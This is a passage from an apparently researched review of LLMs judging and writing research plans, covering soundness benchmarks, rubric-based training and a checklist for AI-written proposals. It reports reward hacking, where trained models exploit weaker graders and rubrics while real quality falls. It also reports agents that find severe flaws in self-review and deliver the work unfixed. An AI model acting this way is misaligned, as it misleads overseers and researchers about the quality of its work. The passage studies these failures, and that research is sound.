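Other studies found that LLM judges lean towards calling ideas novel. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, a 2026 benchmark of novelty judgements, models were given related work with each idea but still tended to avoid the rating "not novel". Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that LLM judges rated model-written research questions as highly novel, but human experts disagreed. Many of the questions were narrow or closely tied to their source papers. The judges often missed this unless the prompt asked about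 it.

### Whether models can reject an unsound plan

A plan that has no way to test its own hypothesis is a more definite failure than a lack of novelty, which is partly a matter of taste. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models could detect such plans in *SoundnessBench*. They extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR and removed the results. They counted a proposal as sound if reviewers had given the paper a high average soundness score and unsound if the score was low, and left out proposals with scores in between.

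With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The table shows the results, and its last column is for a hypothetical pool in which only 20 of every 100 proposals are sound.

| Judge and prompt | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Share of approved proposals that are sound |
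|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary | 91.8% | 74.0% | 24% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 74.6% | 35.4% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% | None approved |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 97.2% | 71.8% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 37% |

Without a filter, 20% of the proposals would be sound. The best filter in the table raises that to 37% and rejects a third of the sound proposals. It could still save money if experiments are expensive, but most of the proposals it approves would be unsound.

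The conference reviewers had read the whole papers, so some of their low scores may reflect disappointing results rather than a bad plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the ones the researchers considered unsound. The proposals came from papers submitted to a conference, so the models may do better or worse on proposals written by AI.

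The models detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound proposals with ones from a different field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It was much worse at rejecting plans with subtler faults, even when it had identified the faults. One proposal claimed that a speech system would need less computation, but listed no measure of computation. GPT-5.4 flagged the omission as "important" and still rated the proposal as sound.

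### Finding a flaw and leaving it in

Agents also leave flaws uncorrected when they review their own research. In 660 of the 800 runs that Fei and colleagues analysed (82.5%), the agent found a severe flaw during its self-review and delivered the work without fixing it. This was the most frequent of their 45 failure patterns and ranked in the top ten for seven of the eight systems.

The figure counts runs rather than flaws, so it doesn't show how often agents fix the flaws they find. An agent that fixed nine flaws and left one would count the same as an agent that fixed none. The runs also had time limits, and some agents may have found a flaw too late to fix it. But a lack of time doesn't explain every case, since the agent that called its own heating forecast result "uninterpretable" could have added the missing persistence baseline with one line of code.

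According to Fei and colleagues, this happens because the agent writes the review as just another piece of text, and nothing in the system makes the report depend on it. They suggest that the software could reject a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, but they didn't test this.

Such a rule might improve honesty more than research, because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied mostly answered criticism by adding caveats, and a caveat would satisfy the rule. For a proposal, the software could instead require a change to the plan for every weakness the model lists. Changing the plan takes little work before anyone has run an experiment. Neither rule would help with an alternative hypothesis that the model never considered, because the review would not mention it.

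### Training a model to write better plans

Goel and colleagues tried to prevent the failures instead of catching them afterwards, by training Qwen3-30B to write plans that satisfy a rubric. The training works as follows:

1. Another model, Llama-4-Maverick, reads a published paper and writes up to three research goals. For each goal it also writes 15 requirements for a good plan and a reference solution.
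2. Claude Sonnet 4 reduces each list to the ten best requirements and keeps the best goal from each paper. For machine learning, this produced 6,872 training goals.
3. Qwen3-30B sees only the goal and writes eight plans. It may reason at any length first, but each final plan must fit within 750 words.
4. A frozen copy of Qwen3-30B, which training does not change, grades the plans. It can see the rubric and the reference solution. It lists each plan's weaknesses, then passes a requirement only if the relevant part of the plan violates none of the seven general guidelines.
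5. The plan's reward is the share of requirements it passes, minus 1 if it breaks the length or format rule.
6. Training makes plans with above-average rewards more likely and plans with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose four of the eight plans pass three requirements each, three plans pass five, and the last passes eight but runs to 900 words. The rewards are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the average across the eight plans is about 0.31. Training therefore favours the three plans that score 0.5 and discourages the long one most. Without the length penalty, plans grew much longer, because a longer plan is more likely to touch on each requirement and LLM judges tend to give longer plans higher scores.

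A model can usefully grade its own plans in this scheme because the grader has a list of requirements that the writer lacks. Checking a plan against that list is easier than working out the requirements from the goal.

Both parts of the grading improved the results. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, passed 29.7% of requirements when trained with both, 20.9% without the rubrics for individual goals, and 19.8% without the general guidelines. Training it to imitate the reference solutions instead reduced the share it passed from 12.0% before training to 3.4%.

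### What the experts preferred

Goel and colleagues then had 25 machine learning experts compare plans from the trained and untrained Qwen3-30B. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 goals and had 45 minutes per comparison. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, which the abstract reports as 70% of goals. The trained model's plans scored an average of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's.

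| Question | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which investigation is more thorough? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to execute? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less unnecessary complexity? | 36.4% |

The trained model's plans were more complete, but also more complicated and somewhat vaguer about what to do. Nobody carried out the plans, so the answers about research outcomes are predictions. Si and colleagues later found that such predictions can be badly wrong.

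Three LLM judges also graded plans for machine learning, medicine and a mix of other sciences. Training improved the scores by 12–22% in relative terms. The untrained model's plans met about 26% of the machine learning requirements on average, so a 15% relative gain there would be about four percentage points.

Training on one field also helped in others. The model trained on medical goals improved by 15% on machine learning goals, which suggests that it learned some general planning skills, not just facts about medicine.

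### Learning to satisfy the grader

A model could raise its reward by exploiting the grader's mistakes instead of writing better plans. Goel and colleagues saw signs of this. The frozen grader's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps the scores from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped tracking them. Later plans contained superfluous details, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version of the model from step 100.

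This safeguard needs a judge stronger than the model being trained. A company training its best model has no such judge and would have to rely on people.

Even a perfect grader would not solve the problem, because the rubric may be incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained model that beat its untrained version when strong judges used the rubric, but lost when similar judges compared the answers without it. The model had learned to include what the rubric listed, but its answers had become worse on qualities such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness.

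Rubric training could therefore reduce omissions in research proposals while adding faulty content. A requirement such as "names a baseline" rewards a plan for adding something, but the plan loses nothing for a false claim elsewhere unless another requirement or guideline covers it. The seven guidelines partly address this, but LLM judges agreed poorly on the two that would matter most here, overlooked flaws and cost.

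*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern over time. An independent measure of quality rose and then fell, while the training score kept improving. The paper proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't rely on a fixed template. This makes the listed requirements harder to exploit, but it can't reward a quality that no requirement mentions.

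### PaperGym

A rubric can also be too easy to satisfy because the question reveals its requirements. If the goal asks for a fully automated system and the rubric requires one, a plan can meet that requirement by repeating the goal. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a model check which requirements it could infer from the question alone, and it could infer 31.3% of those in Goel and colleagues' machine learning collection.

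Wang and colleagues reduced this to 3.7% by writing each question from a paper's goal and background, and a reference answer from the same paper's method and experimental design. They then used the reference answer to help write and rank the requirements. Their collection has 20,000 questions from computer science, physics and economics, and about a third of the requirements concern experiments.

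Their training has two stages. In the first, one copy of the model sees the rubric and another doesn't. The copy without the rubric writes a plan and learns to match the other copy's probabilities for each successive word, so it gets feedback on every word instead of one score for the whole plan. The second stage uses rubric scores as rewards, much as Goel and colleagues did.

Together, the two stages raised the average scores of three small Qwen3 models on five benchmarks by 4.8 to 5.6 points. On the benchmark for experimental design, the score of the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, rose from 17.0 to 21.9 out of 100. That is a real gain for a small model, but Claude Sonnet 5 scored 39.6 without this training.

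No experts compared the plans. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the requirements, measured how many of them the questions revealed, and scored the plans on all five benchmarks. If the model consistently overlooks certain problems, that could affect both the training data and the results.

It is also unclear how low the overlap between questions and requirements should be. Some requirements should repeat the constraints in the goal, because a plan must respect them. A requirement that nobody could infer from the question may just describe the original authors' choice, and a good plan that uses a different method would then fail it.

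### Retrieval, criticism and clarifying questions

Giving judges related papers helped less than expected. When Sternlicht and colleagues added five abstracts to each novelty judgement, some judges improved, by at most 16 points, and others didn't. In one case, a judge correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel until it was given a separate paper on each, then rejected the idea as a combination of existing concepts. In another case, a judge correctly identified an idea as a broad mix of known parts, then called it novel because none of the five papers contained the whole mix.

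Better searching didn't remove the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited web searches cost ten times as much as Claude Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts, but scored 78 out of 100 on single ideas, 11 points lower.

Retrieval modestly improved judgments of soundness. Ho and colleagues tested ScholarEval, a system that searches the literature before scoring a proposal. On a subset of proposals, ScholarEval at its strictest setting approved 73.3% of the sound ones and 65.7% of the unsound ones, while ordinary prompting approved 98.3% and 92.6%.

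Criticism and revision can improve a plan without training the model. In Mishra and colleagues' system, a critic writes its own criteria, reviews the plan and returns it for revision until it approves the plan. With this procedure, Qwen3-30B met 33.1% of the machine learning requirements in Goel and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 31.4% for their trained model. Changing the judge can affect scores by far more than this difference. Unrevised medical plans by another model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 59.4% with Mishra and colleagues' judge and 38.7% with Goel and colleagues' judges.

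The critic's main limitation was its incomplete criteria, which covered about 70% of the actual requirements. Most of the requirements it missed were specific to the problem. GPT-OSS-120B's scores improved by up to about 4% when it used its own criteria, compared with 23–26% when it had the real rubric.

Changing which model reviewed the solutions made little difference. On 1,214 problems from published papers, an LLM judge rated 70–74% of GPT-OSS-120B's solutions successful, whichever of three models reviewed them. With GPT-OSS-120B as the reviewer, the judge rated only 35% of the smaller Mistral-24B's solutions successful. Every solution was reviewed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reviews helped.

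Clarifying questions have a similar limitation. In Ma and colleagues' tests, supplying the missing detail made nearly every specification ready to implement. GPT-5.6 Sol usually wrote a good question when given the location of the gap, but it rarely found the gap by itself. A person who points out the unclear step can therefore help more than another round of automatic review.

### A checklist for reading an AI-written proposal

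Each check below targets one kind of failure. Nobody has tested the list as a whole, and readers who know the field will apply it better.

1. **Vague method.** Go through the method as if you had to program it, and mark every point where you would have to guess. Ask the author about those points, because GPT-5.6 Sol produced a usable specification only 14% of the time when Ma and colleagues asked it to fill the gaps itself.
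2. **Missing comparison.** Look for a baseline with the same computation, data and tuning as the new method, and an ablation for each important component. Fei and colleagues found missing baselines or ablations in 46.8% of runs.
3. **A test that can't fail.** Name a realistic result that would count against the hypothesis. In 44.6% of the same runs, the hypothesis was unfalsifiable.
4. **Unsuitable data or metrics.** Open the dataset and confirm that it contains what the metric needs. One 2024 proposal used StereoSet for question answering, although it has no correct answers for that task.
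5. **Unrealistic assumption.** Find the one condition the method can't do without, and test it first. Trehan and Chopra's jailbreak detector missed 85–98% of harmful prompts because it wrongly assumed that a jailbroken model's answers would vary.
6. **Excessive cost.** Add up the computation and labour for the whole plan, including baselines and human evaluation. When researchers carried out 24 AI ideas for Si and colleagues, they had to replace the human evaluation in six.
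7. **Invented or misused sources.** Look up every reference, and read the ones that the argument depends on. Zhang and colleagues found invented or incorrect references in 8–72% of AI-written papers, depending on the agent.
8. **Repeated work.** Search for the steps of the method, not its name. Gupta and Pruthi's experts confirmed close matches with earlier work for 24% of AI-written research documents.
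9. **Known but uncorrected flaws.** Read the proposal's own list of risks and check that the plan changes in response to each serious one. Fei and colleagues' 82.5% is the reason not to treat an admitted flaw as a solved one.
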